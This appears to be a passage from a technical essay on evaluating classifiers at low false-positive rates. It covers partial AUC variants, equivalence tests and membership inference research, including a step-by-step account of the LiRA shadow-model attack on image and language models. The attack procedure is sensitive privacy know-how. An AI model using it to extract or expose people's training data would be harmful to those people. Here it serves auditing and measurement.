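Subtracting the chance area leaves *s* · (α − α²/2), and dividing by the largest possible gain, α − α²/2, leaves *s*. The standardised value is therefore 0.5 + *s*/2 for every α, the same as the full AUROC.

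Choosing a smaller α doesn't help. With *s* = 1%, the standardised value is 0.505 whether the range ends at 100% or at 0.1%. The same holds in Dodd and Pepe's simulation, where *s* = 30%. The true areas were 0.0158 for FPRs up to 5%, 0.074 for FPRs up to 20% and 0.649 for the whole curve, and the standardised value is about 0.65 in all three cases.

This happens because the standardised value compares the score with a perfect classifier, which would catch every positive. A score that catches 1% of positives without false alarms achieves only 1% of the possible gain. When α is small, the standardised value is roughly 0.5 plus half the average TPR over the range, so it depends on how many positives the score catches and barely on how few false alarms it raises.

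Dividing the raw area by the chance area solves this problem. Under dilution the ratio is

area(α) / (α²/2) = 2*s*/α + 1 − *s*.

For *s* = 1%, the ratio is about 3 at α = 1% and 21 at α = 0.1%. It equals the average TPR over the range divided by the average FPR, so it resembles lift. It is larger than the lift at α because it includes lower FPRs, where lift is higher. Its maximum is 2/α, so it means little unless the researcher also states α.

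In the normal example with unequal spreads, TPR(*t*) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*t*)/2). Integrating up to α = 1% gives a raw area of 0.00094, which is about 19 times the chance area and corresponds to an average TPR of 9.4%. The standardised value does rise in this example, from 0.5 at chance to 0.545. The table compares this example with dilution.

| Range of FPR | Dilution (*s* = 1%): standardised | Dilution: raw area / chance area | Unequal spread: standardised | Unequal spread: raw area / chance area |
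|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 0.505 | 1.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 to 10% | 0.505 | 1.19 | 0.576 | 3.9 |
| 0 to 1% | 0.505 | 2.99 | 0.545 | 19 |
| 0 to 0.1% | 0.505 | 21 | 0.523 | 95 |

When the spreads are unequal, narrowing the false-positive range raises the standardised value above 0.5, because the narrower range leaves out the positives at the bottom of the ranking and the upper tail contains many positives. The value falls again as α shrinks further, although each flag becomes more reliable. If only 1% of positives at the top and 1% at the bottom cancel out, the value at α = 1% is again about 0.505. It therefore depends on the share of positives that can be detected, whatever the mechanism.

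Scores worse than chance are even harder to recognise on this scale. The lowest possible raw area, 0, standardises to 0.497 at α = 1% and 0.487 at α = 5%. Both values mean that no positive outscores any of the top negatives, but a reader used to AUROC would take either one for chance.

#### A test of model ancestry

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests methods for deciding whether one language model derives from another, using 98 pairs of related models as positives and 672 pairs of unrelated models as negatives. It reports AUROC, standardised partial AUC up to an FPR of 5%, and TPR at an FPR of 1%. The table shows its results for three older methods.

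| Method | AUROC | Standardised partial AUC (FPR up to 5%) | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 0.541 | 7.1% |
| MPT | 0.556 | 0.613 | 19.4% |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 0.568 | 10.2% |

LLMPrint's first two values look like chance, but its TPR means that it finds seven related pairs, while a random score would find about one. By McClish's formula, a standardised value of 0.541 means an average TPR of about 10% over the range, roughly four times the chance value. MPT has a much lower AUROC than LLMmap but finds almost twice as many related pairs at an FPR of 1%.

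LLMPrint's results also differ with how the original model was trained. Its AUROC was 0.428 and its TPR was 2.0% when the original had only basic training, compared with 0.615 and 14.3% when the original had also learned to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the older methods' poor results on the basic models to mismatched prompts, because they tested those models with plain text but many of the suspected copies with a chat format. The combined AUROC of 0.516 therefore mixes comparisons where LLMPrint ranks worse than chance with comparisons where it has some success.

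However, LLMPrint's performance at low FPRs is not strong evidence that the method is reliable. An FPR of 1% allows only six false alarms among 672 negatives, and the same models appear in many pairs, so the results are not independent. In a second test with more varied prompts and settings, LLMPrint's AUROC rose to 0.551, but its TPR at an FPR of 1% fell to zero.

In the same tables, LLMmap has the lowest possible standardised value, 0.487, on the basic models, with an AUROC of 0.480 and a TPR of 0 at an FPR of 1%. On McClish's scale, 0.487 means that practically no related pair outscored any of the top 5% of unrelated pairs, so the method was far worse than guessing in that range.

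### Other limits on the area

Some medical tests are useful only if they catch most patients with a disease. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, therefore count only the area where FPR is below one limit and TPR is above another. In one illustration, they require an FPR of at most 50% and a TPR of at least 65%. This excludes the low-TPR part of the plot, where a small reliable subset would appear. Under dilution with *s* = 1%, TPR is 50.5% at an FPR of 50%, so the area is zero, as it is for a random score.

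In *FairPOT*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that users often don't know which FPRs matter. A doctor screening for a disease that affects 3% of patients may find it easier to choose to examine the 10% with the highest scores than to choose an FPR range. Their version of partial AUC uses only the highest-scoring share of all items and measures how often a positive in that share outscores a negative in it. In the dilution example with equal numbers of positives and negatives, its value for the top 1% of items is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for a random score, so it reveals the subset.

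But this measure depends on the order of the items within the top share, not on how many of them are positive. If the top share contains 110 of 10,000 positives and 10 of 10,000 negatives, in random order, the measure is 0.5 even though the lift is 11. Researchers who use it should therefore also report how many of the top items are positive.

### Choosing α and reporting the result

All these measures require choosing a range, and the choice can change the conclusion. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes McClish's comparison of two ROC curves for one person reading CT scans with and without the patients' clinical histories. The curves differed significantly at an FPR of exactly 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%. A researcher who saw both results before choosing could report whichever suited their argument.

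Estimates at low FPRs are noisy, which makes selective reporting easier. If both classes are large and equal in size, a random score has a lift of at least 3 almost a third of the time at a threshold with one false alarm, but only about once in a thousand times at a threshold with ten. Averaging over a range of FPRs reduces the noise but does not remove it. In the example of Robin and colleagues, the 95% interval for the raw area ran from 0.016 to 0.050. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* also warns that comparisons of partial AUCs may lack statistical power and depend strongly on the chosen range.

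No single α suits every use either. Dodd and Pepe argue that the range should depend on the costs of false alarms and the benefits of correct detections, and that statisticians cannot settle these alone. They found that published FPRs for a prostate cancer blood test ranged from 10% to 70% at the same standard threshold, and they chose to study FPRs up to 40%. A monitor that scans millions of outputs would need a far lower limit.

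These are good reasons not to rely on one number, but they do not justify returning to AUROC, because giving every FPR equal weight is also a choice. It is better to fix α before seeing the scores, based on the intended use and the number of negatives, and to publish the full curve on logarithmic axes as well. Fixing α in advance prevents the researcher from picking the most flattering point, and the curve lets readers with other needs look up the result at the FPR that matters to them. If the intended use requires an FPR of 0.01% and the evaluation has only 672 negatives, the researcher should say that there are too few negatives to measure performance at that rate.

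Neither step solves the pooling problem. As in the example of poems and contracts, a shared threshold finds separable positives at low FPRs only if some of them are in the highest-scoring group. Researchers who suspect this problem need to calculate the measure within each group.

The table shows which measures reveal each mechanism in the running examples, with a shared threshold for the pooled groups.

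| Measure | Dilution (*s* = 1%) | Cancellation (unequal spread) | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUROC | no (0.505) | no (0.5) | no |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | yes (1.1%) | yes (6.1%) | only if the top group contains positives |
| ROC curve on logarithmic axes | yes | yes, but the dip is hard to see | only if the top group contains positives |
| Raw area / chance area, α = 1% | yes (3) | yes (19) | only if the top group contains positives |
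| Standardised partial AUC, α = 1% | no (0.505) | weakly (0.545) | only if the top group contains many positives |
| Two-way partial AUC, FPR ≤ 50% and TPR ≥ 65% | no (0) | no (0) | no (0) |

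## Evidence from membership inference

Researchers in membership inference have measured this problem most closely, largely because their experiments are easy to control. When they train a model themselves, they know which records it trained on. They can test as many non-members as members, and they can retrain the model on a different random half of the data, so that a record is a member in one run and a non-member in another. A typical experiment on images has 25,000 negatives, compared with 14 in the gene study described earlier.

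False alarms also matter for a practical reason. Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers use membership inference as a step in extracting training data from a model. Missing a record does such an attacker little harm, but every false alarm makes the extracted data less trustworthy.

### The loss-threshold attack

The simple attack from the previous section flags a record if the model's error on it, called the loss, is low. For an image classifier, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so a confident correct answer has a loss near zero. Training lowers the loss on members, so the attack assumes that a low loss indicates membership.

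In Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, which used 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, this attack had a balanced accuracy of 60% but did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. If that 1% is 500 of the 50,000 images, the attack flagged about 240 members and 260 non-members, a lift of 0.92, which is within sampling error of 1. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members. The attack could therefore identify about 2% of the non-members without error, but it could not reliably identify any members.

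A very high loss is more informative than a very low one, which may mean only that the image is easy. This model had learned to classify its training images correctly, so an image it gets badly wrong was almost certainly not in its training set.

### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) to judge each record against its own baseline. It uses shadow models, which are models that the attacker trains in the same way as the target model but on data of the attacker's choice. For each record, the attack has five steps:

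1. Train a number of shadow models on random samples of data, so that half of them train on the record ("in" models) and half do not ("out" models).
2. Run every shadow model on the record and note the probability *p* that it gives to the correct class. Convert this to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value from minus infinity to infinity.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of the converted values, separately for the "in" and "out" models.
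4. Run the target model on the record and convert its probability in the same way.
5. Divide the density of that value under a normal distribution fitted to the "in" models by its density under one fitted to the "out" models. This ratio is the record's score.

Suppose the converted value for an unusual image averages 2 in the "out" models and 6 in the "in" models, while for an easy image it averages 8 and 9, respectively. All the standard deviations are 1. If the target model gives 6 for the unusual image and 8 for the easy one, the loss-threshold attack ranks the easy image as the likelier member. LiRA ranks the unusual image higher because its ratio is about 3,000, compared with about 0.6 for the easy image.

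LiRA only approximates the optimal test given by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. That test would compare the probability of obtaining the entire target model with and without the record in its training data, but nobody can calculate these probabilities. LiRA instead uses a single number, the model's confidence on the record. Its likelihood ratio is therefore optimal only among tests that use that number, and only if the normal distributions fit well.

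The conversion in step 2 improves the fit because the converted values are roughly normal, whereas raw probabilities crowd together near 0 and 1 and their logarithms are skewed. The fitted normal distribution also lets the attacker estimate how rare a value is when it falls outside the range of the shadow models. A rival method by Ye and colleagues uses the observed "out" losses directly, so an attacker with *N* shadow models cannot target an FPR below 1/*N*, which is about 0.4% for 256 models.

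The attacker can reuse the same shadow models for every record if each record is in half of their training sets. A CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so training 256 would take about 26 hours. Another version of LiRA needs less compute because it uses no "in" models. It measures only how unusual the target model's confidence would be for a model that had never trained on the record.

### What calibration for each record recovers

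LiRA corrects for the extreme form of pooling described earlier, in which every record is its own group. Carlini and colleagues added the parts of this correction one at a time on CIFAR-10 to measure how much each contributes.

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% |
| + a separate threshold for each record | 1.7% |
| + converted probabilities | 1.9% |
| + normal distributions | 5.6% |
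| + mirrored and shifted copies of each image | 8.4% |

Adding the conversion and the extra copies to the loss attack without separate thresholds for each record gave a TPR of only 0.1%, which is chance level. The other improvements were therefore useful only with per-record calibration. The version without "in" models, which needs less compute, reached 7.1%.

They also compared LiRA with earlier attacks under the same conditions. Two of the earlier attacks in the table calibrate for each record. One, by Sablayrolles and colleagues, gives every record its own loss threshold, and the other is the attack by Long and colleagues described earlier. CIFAR-100 is a similar set of photographs with 100 classes instead of 10.

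| Attack | CIFAR-10: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: balanced accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

On CIFAR-10, balanced accuracy ranks the three older attacks in the reverse order of TPR. A researcher who chose by accuracy would have kept the loss threshold and discarded both attacks that can identify members. On CIFAR-100, the loss threshold was right 78% of the time but identified no members at an FPR of 0.1%.

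LiRA variants that converted the model's confidence in different ways also had similar AUROCs, between 0.68 and 0.72, but their TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude. Some of the attacked models had identical gaps between training and test accuracy, the usual measure of overfitting, yet one was 100 times as vulnerable as another.

Most of these scores are well above chance on average. They show that average performance can differ from performance at low false-positive rates, but only the attack by Long and colleagues comes close to performing at chance on average while still identifying some members reliably.

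A further experiment by Carlini and colleagues suggests that the tail comes from unusual training images, which is close to the dilution model. They added 1,000 such images to the training data and measured the distance between the "in" and "out" distributions for each image. The distances clustered around zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but were larger for images from another source and much larger for images with random wrong labels.

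### Attacks on language models without shadow models

In the same study, thresholding the loss of a small GPT-2 language model gave a balanced accuracy of 50.0% and a TPR of 0.1% at an FPR of 0.1%, both at chance. On the same task, LiRA reached a balanced accuracy of 65.6% and a TPR of 1.4% at the same FPR. The model therefore leaked information about which texts it was trained on, which the loss threshold failed to detect.

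Few researchers can run LiRA on a large language model, because training even one shadow model usually takes too much compute. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) therefore tested five attacks that need less compute on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Their training data, the Pile, comes from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and web pages. Every attack had an AUROC below 0.6 on every source except GitHub, and AUROCs on samples from the entire Pile ranged from 0.499 to 0.558.

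The best attack overall takes the target model's loss on a text and subtracts another language model's loss on the same text. This is a crude form of calibration that uses one reference model instead of many shadow models. On samples from the entire Pile, its AUROC against the largest Pythia model was 0.558, compared with 0.513 for the target model's loss alone.

Duan and colleagues also measured TPR at an FPR of 1% and report similar trends. This is some evidence against a large hidden tail, at least for these five attacks at that FPR. They attribute the attacks' poor performance partly to the fact that large language models train on an enormous number of texts, most of them only about once. Attacks did better on models trained for several epochs (complete passes through the training data).

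Membership is also less clear-cut for text than for images. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in non-member Wikipedia texts also appeared in the training data, as did 41.0% of those in non-member medical papers. A non-member may score like a member because the model trained on much of its wording. Such texts count as false positives, and a few of them among the highest scores would lower TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

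### LiRA with thousands of language models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether weak attacks caused the weak results. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each attack. In their main experiment, they trained each model for one pass over its texts, with 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, the recommended ratio under a well-known scaling law.

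AUROC was 0.592 for the model with 10 million parameters, 0.699 for 85 million, 0.689 for 302 million, 0.547 for 489 million, 0.654 for 604 million and 0.553 for about 1 billion. At every FPR Hayes and colleagues examined, TPR rose with size up to 302 million parameters and then dropped sharply at 489 million. They had expected TPR to stay about the same. They note that TPR was tiny in the most affected range, so a few texts crossing the threshold could make a large difference.

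These AUROCs are mostly higher than those Duan and colleagues reported, so better calibration probably recovers a signal that attacks using less compute miss. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different models and data.

However, a higher AUROC did not make the top scores reliable. For a model with 140 million parameters and an AUROC of about 0.68, 713 of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores were members. With about 7 million texts in each class, this corresponds to an FPR of about 0.004% and a lift of only 2.5. If the scores followed two normal distributions with equal spread and the same AUROC, the lift at that FPR would be about 12. The highest scores therefore separate members from non-members less well than the AUROC suggests, whereas a hidden reliable subset would separate them better.

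Hayes and colleagues also estimated the probability that LiRA would correctly identify each of 16.8 million texts as a member, using 64 target models. The mean over all texts was 0.543, and a single text's probability varied between target models with an average standard deviation of 0.143. For many texts, the prediction could change with the order of the training data. Some texts were easier to identify than others, especially long ones and those used late in training.

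Training for more epochs raised AUROC but lowered TPR at low FPRs. When a model with 44 million parameters trained twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it, AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744, but the attack did worse at low FPRs after the second epoch than after the first. Over ten epochs, AUROC for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797, while TPR at the lowest FPRs fell. A developer who tracked only AUROC would have wrongly concluded that the most confident identifications were becoming more reliable.

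### Near-chance averages with a raised tail

*Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) reports results that look more like a hidden tail. Its attack, CAMIA, uses the model's loss on each token instead of the average over the text. It measures, for example, how quickly the loss falls through the text, how much it fluctuates and how many tokens have a low loss. One version compares each measurement with those of known non-members and adds up the resulting p-values. Another trains a logistic regression on known members and non-members.

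The most relevant results are for Pile-CC, the general web pages in the Pile, where AUROCs are close to 0.5. The attacks below target the Pythia model with 70 million parameters. The percentages in the published tables are consistent with a test set of 700 members per run, drawn from a pool of about 1,000. If each run also had 700 non-members, an FPR of 1% would allow seven false alarms, and a random score would flag about eight members on average. The last column below gives the approximate probability that a random score would flag at least as many members as the attack did.

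| Attack | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Members flagged (of 700) | Probability for a random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 2.13% | 15 | 7% |
| Zlib | 0.51 | 3.23% | 23 | 0.3% |
| CAMIA, logistic regression | 0.51 | 1.09% | 8 | 50% |
| Loss threshold | 0.53 | 1.94% | 14 | 9% |
| CAMIA, sum of p-values | 0.53 | 4.0% | 28 | 0.03% |

Sampling error could therefore easily explain a TPR of about 2%, even though it is twice the chance value. Values of 3% and 4% are harder to explain this way. Chang and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs, but each run split the same texts differently, so the runs provide much less information than ten independent samples would. The repeated runs do not weaken the evidence, though, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the 4% even after allowing for the choice of the best of several attacks.

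Zlib had a lower AUROC than the loss threshold but flagged more members. The logistic regression had the highest TPR of any attack on arXiv papers but did no better than chance on web pages.

The raised tail may have a cause other than membership. Chang and colleagues used data from which Duan and colleagues had removed every non-member with 20% or more of its seven-word sequences in the training data. This filter makes members and non-members more distinct, but it also removes ordinary non-members that share common phrases with other texts. Without the filter, Duan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.494 for the loss threshold on Pile-CC with a model of the same size, compared with 0.53 with the filter.

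To check for such differences, Chang and colleagues trained a classifier that uses only the words of a text, not the language model. On Pile-CC, its AUROC was 0.53 and its TPR at an FPR of 1% was 0.56%. This low TPR does not prove that the texts are alike in the tail, because results from the other sources suggest that the check is insensitive there. On arXiv papers and GitHub code, the same classifier had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.82, so the classes clearly differed in vocabulary, yet its TPR was 0.0% on both. The classifier may have given its highest score to many texts, so that no threshold could produce a low FPR.

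For the same reason, high TPRs on those other sources are weak evidence of membership leakage. CAMIA identified 23% of members on arXiv papers at an FPR of 1%, but the loss threshold and the classifier that never used the model both had an AUROC of 0.73.

On Pile-CC, TPR using the sum of p-values rose steadily with the size of the Pythia model, from 4.0% at 70 million parameters to 10.7% at 12 billion. This favours membership as the explanation, because larger models memorise more and the texts stayed the same. However, a better language model could also make a difference between the member and non-member texts easier to detect, so the pattern does not settle the question. A stronger test would use members and non-members from a random split, with no filter, and at least 10,000 of each.

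### How repeatable low-FPR results are

An attack that works on one model may fail on another that differs only in its random seed. Hayes and colleagues repeated one experiment with 16 target models of each size. TPR varied more at lower FPRs and for larger models. In one case, AUROC was similar for all the target models, but LiRA failed catastrophically at small FPRs against one of them. A single training run could therefore have greatly overestimated or underestimated the attack's success.

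On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues found that the attack improved little beyond 64 shadow models but got rapidly worse with fewer, because the attacker then has too few values to estimate each record's variance. With fewer models, the attack worked better when it used one variance for all records and estimated only the means separately. A TPR near zero may therefore occur because the attacker used too few shadow models, even when the target model leaks membership.

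Some scores are also too coarse to have a tail. The RMIA attack compares each record with a set of reference records and counts how many it beats. With 10,000 reference records, the score has only about 10,000 possible values, so many records can tie at the top. In tests by Hayes and colleagues, a stricter rule for what counts as beating a reference record left AUROC almost unchanged but reduced TPR at an FPR of 0.01% to zero. With 300,000 reference records, the attack had a useful TPR even at much lower FPRs. A missing tail is therefore a reason to check how many negatives share the highest score.

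The attacker's knowledge of the data can affect AUROC and TPR at low FPRs differently. LiRA worked equally well when the shadow models and the target model trained on different images from the same source. When the shadow models' images came from another source, TPR fell at low FPRs, but AUROC was much higher. Carlini and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it.

To achieve the published TPRs, an attacker must also find the right threshold. Researchers set it using known non-members, but an outsider attacking a commercial model may not have any. A publisher who suspects that a company trained on its books would need comparable books that the company certainly did not use. Hayes and colleagues describe calibrating FPR in practice as an unresolved problem. Even if a tail exists in an experiment, attackers may therefore be unable to exploit it elsewhere.

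### When one record is enough

TPR at a low FPR is also an average, because it is the share of all members that an attack identifies. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, object that a person whose record leaks cares little whether 0.1% or 10% of the other records leak too.

They make the point with an absurd defence called "name and shame". It protects every record but one by producing no model at all. Its only output is 1 if a particular record is in the training data and 0 if it is not. The membership of that record is completely exposed, yet every attack satisfies

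TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|*D*|,

where |*D*| is the number of members and non-members in the evaluation. The exposed record is a member half of the time, and it is then one of |*D*|/2 members, so it adds 1/|*D*| to TPR on average. With 50,000 records, TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is at most 0.102%, a lift of 1.02. Adding more safe records would bring this even closer to 1, although the exposed record would be no safer.

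This is dilution in which only one record is separable. A logarithmic ROC curve would not reveal it either. If the exposed record is a member, it ranks above all the non-members, but a random ranking also puts a member first half of the time. Only repeated training runs, some with the record and some without it, would show that the same record ranks first every time it is a member.

#### Measuring one record at a time

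Aerni and colleagues ran this kind of test on CIFAR-10 with 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the images. For each image, they calculated how often LiRA flagged it among models trained with it (TPR) and among models trained without it (FPR), using a separate threshold for each image. With about 10,000 models in each group, an FPR of 0.1% meant about ten false alarms per image.

In the usual evaluation over all images, LiRA had a TPR of about 4% at an FPR of 0.1%. For the most vulnerable image, the TPR was 99.9%. The highest of 50,000 estimates is normally too high, but luck could not produce a value so close to 100% over about 10,000 runs.

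The few most vulnerable images had wrong labels, such as people labelled "truck", or showed something ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. TPR was only 63% across the 500 most vulnerable images, so even an evaluation restricted to that 1% would have understated the risk to the single most vulnerable image.

#### Canaries

Few researchers have the compute for 20,000 training runs. Aerni and colleagues therefore recommend canaries, records that the evaluator deliberately makes vulnerable and adds to the training data. They gave 500 images random wrong labels, included each one in 32 of 64 training sets, and measured TPR on these images alone. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false alarms. The ROC curve for the canaries was close to that of the most vulnerable real image, but required 64 training runs instead of 20,000.

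They then used canaries to re-examine five methods that aim to protect training data but offer no formal guarantee. TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 2 to more than 50 times as high on canaries as on ordinary images. One method trains its final model only on synthetic images. It had seemed one of the most private of the five, but its TPR on canaries was 72.2%, the second highest.

The right canaries depend on the defence. Wrong labels have little effect on a method that learns mainly from unlabelled images, so Aerni and colleagues used images from a different source as canaries and reached a TPR of up to 65%. Another defence, SELENA, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, and the final model learns about each image only from the models that did not train on it. The attack's TPR against SELENA was 13.8% on mislabelled images, but 52.7% when a duplicate of each image could also be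 in the training data, because the wrong label could reach the final model through the duplicate.

The canaries should also not resemble each other. If many of them showed boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and each image would be less unusual.

A high TPR on canaries shows that a training method can expose some records, but it doesn't show how many real records are equally exposed. The average over all members is a better measure of that. An auditor needs both measurements, because a TPR of 4% over the whole dataset could mean slight exposure for many people or complete exposure for a few.

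A low TPR on canaries is harder to interpret than a high one, because the canaries may be of the wrong kind. Testing SELENA only on isolated, mislabeled images would have missed most of the leakage. Aerni and colleagues describe the systematic search for strong canaries as an open problem, so a low TPR is evidence only about the kinds of record and attack that the evaluator tried.

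## Testing the claim that a classifier has no signal in the tail

Failing to find a signal is weak evidence of its absence unless the test would probably have found one. With 1,000 items per class, a test on AUROC would usually miss a reliably separable 1% of positives that a count of the highest-scoring items would usually find. A researcher who wants to claim that a score has no useful signal in the tail must show that its TPR is below some tolerable limit, and the claim then applies only to that score.

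### How many items a test needs

If a score is uninformative and has no ties, the standard error of its AUROC with *n* items in each class is about 1/√(6*n*), or 0.013 for *n* = 1,000. Under dilution with *s* = 1%, the true AUROC is 0.505, which is 0.4 standard errors above chance. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this about 10% of the time, not much more often than the 5% of the time it would flag an uninformative score.

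The probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size is its power. Researchers often aim for 80%, which here requires

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² / (6 · 0.005²) ≈ 41,000

items per class. The numbers in the first bracket are the normal quantiles for a 5% significance level and 80% power.

Counting the highest-scoring items takes far less data. With 1,000 items per class, a threshold at an FPR of 0.1% would flag about 11 positives and 1 negative. If the score were uninformative, each of these 12 items would be equally likely to come from either class, and the probability that at least 11 were positive would be 13/4,096, or about 0.003. The probability is the same if the researcher sets the threshold at the second-highest-scoring negative and finds 11 positives above it. With that rule, seven positives are enough for significance at the 5% level, and dilution with *s* = 1% would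 produce at least seven about 94% of the time.

The count's advantage over AUROC is smaller if the subset is only partly separable. If the scores are normal and the separable 1% is shifted up by two standard deviations, a test based on counts at an FPR of 0.1% needs about 11,000 items per class for 80% power, compared with about 58,000 for a test based on AUROC. If cancellation makes AUROC exactly 0.5, an AUROC test can't detect the signal at any sample size. In the earlier example with unequal spreads, a threshold that flags one negative in 1,000 would still flag about 61 positives in 1,000.

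These calculations only cover the sampling of test items. A claim about a training method must also allow for differences between training runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) models both sources of variation for detectors of unfamiliar images. If every run uses the same test items, more runs give a more precise result for those items, which the paper says is usually what a benchmark comparison is meant to measure. But extra runs don't add negatives, so they can't make up for a test set with too few negatives to measure an FPR of 0.1%.

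### Equivalence tests on AUROC

An ordinary test starts from the hypothesis of no difference, which a small study can easily fail to reject. In an equivalence test, the researcher has to collect enough data to reject the hypothesis that the difference is at least as large as a stated margin.

The standard method uses two one-sided tests. For a margin of 0.05, one test must reject the hypothesis that AUROC is 0.45 or lower, and the other must reject the hypothesis that it is 0.55 or higher. If both tests use the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 0.45 and 0.55.

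The dilution example passes the test for an AUROC within 0.05 of chance. With 1,000 items per class and a measured AUROC of 0.505, the 90% interval runs from about 0.484 to 0.526. In repeated evaluations of this size, the score would pass about 96% of the time, even though a count of the top items would reveal its reliable subset about 94% of the time. The AUROC is within 0.05 of chance, but a correctly ordered score with an AUROC of 0.55 could still catch 10.1% of positives at an FPR of 0.1%.

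A smaller margin requires many more items. With a margin of 0.005, an evaluation would need about 57,000 items per class to pass 80% of the time, even if the true AUROC were exactly 0.5. Passing would still not rule out signal in the tail, because below-chance separation elsewhere on the ROC curve can cancel above-chance separation at low false-positive rates.

An equivalence test is better than reporting that a confidence interval includes 0.5, since a very wide interval may include almost any value. Verbal descriptions call for the same caution. *WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu et al., 2026) reports that two language models had difficulty telling artificially inserted software bugs from historical ones in blinded comparisons. Such a result is stronger if it rules out all but a narrow range of AUROCs, and it applies only to the two models tested.

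Ties can make an equivalence test too easy to pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) altered the internal activations of eight language models in some runs and asked the models whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the answers had an AUROC of about 0.5007, and an equivalence test put the advantage over chance below 0.0015. With independent scores and no ties, the standard error for that many pairs would be about 0.004, too large for such a tight bound. The models probably gave the same answer in most runs, which would explain the bound because tied scores keep AUROC close to 0.5 with little sampling error. One model always gave the same answer, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5, and a constant score like this would pass an equivalence test with any margin.

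For yes-or-no answers, AUROC exceeds 0.5 by half the difference between TPR and FPR. If that excess is at most 0.0015, TPR can exceed FPR by up to 0.3 percentage points. This difference is negligible if the models often report changes that did not happen, but if such false reports are very rare, the few reports the models make could still be reliable.

### An equivalence test for the tail

A researcher can apply the same logic directly to the TPR at a low FPR:

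1. Before looking at any scores, choose the FPR of interest, α, and the largest TPR that would be too small to matter. For example, α might be 0.1% and the TPR limit 0.5%, a lift of 5.
2. Set the threshold using negatives kept only for this purpose.
3. Score a new set of positives and count how many exceed the threshold.
4. Calculate an upper 95% confidence limit for the TPR from the exact binomial distribution. If it is below 0.5%, conclude that the score has no tail of the size that matters.

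The exact binomial limit is the TPR at which a count as low as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. Normal approximations are unreliable here because the counts are small.

With a threshold whose FPR is exactly 0.1%, about 1,300 positives are enough. The table shows the upper limit for each possible count.

| Positives above the threshold (of 1,300) | Upper 95% limit for TPR | Below 0.5%? |
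|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23% | yes |
| 1 | 0.36% | yes |
| 2 | 0.48% | yes |
| 3 | 0.60% | no |

A useless score has a true TPR of 0.1% at this threshold, so it would flag at most two positives, and so pass the test, about 86% of the time. Dilution with *s* = 1% would put about 14 positives above the threshold and would pass less than once in 10,000 tries. Showing a stricter limit, such as a TPR of at most 0.2% (a lift of 2), would require more data, about 10,000 positives.

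An upper bound on TPR at one FPR also holds at every lower FPR, because raising the threshold cannot flag more positives. But the same bound allows a higher lift at lower FPRs. A TPR of 0.5% is a lift of 5 at an FPR of 0.1% and a lift of 50 at 0.01%. The researcher should therefore set α to the lowest FPR at which anyone might use the score.

#### Setting the threshold

The negatives usually determine the cost. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) describes how to choose a threshold so that the true FPR is very likely to be below α. The safest choice is the highest score among the negatives set aside for the purpose. If the threshold's true FPR were α or more, all *n* of these negatives would fall at or below it with a probability of at most (1 − α)^*n*. This must not exceed the permitted error rate δ, so the researcher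 needs at least

*n* = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

negatives. For α = 0.1% and δ = 5%, this is about 3,000. An FPR of 1% needs about 300 negatives, and 0.01% needs about 30,000. The same numbers apply to checking a threshold fixed in advance, where none of the new negatives may exceed it. As *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, if even the highest negative cannot give the guarantee, no lower one can. With the 672 unrelated pairs in the model-ancestry test described earlier, the lowest FPR that anyone could certify at 95% confidence is about 0.45%.

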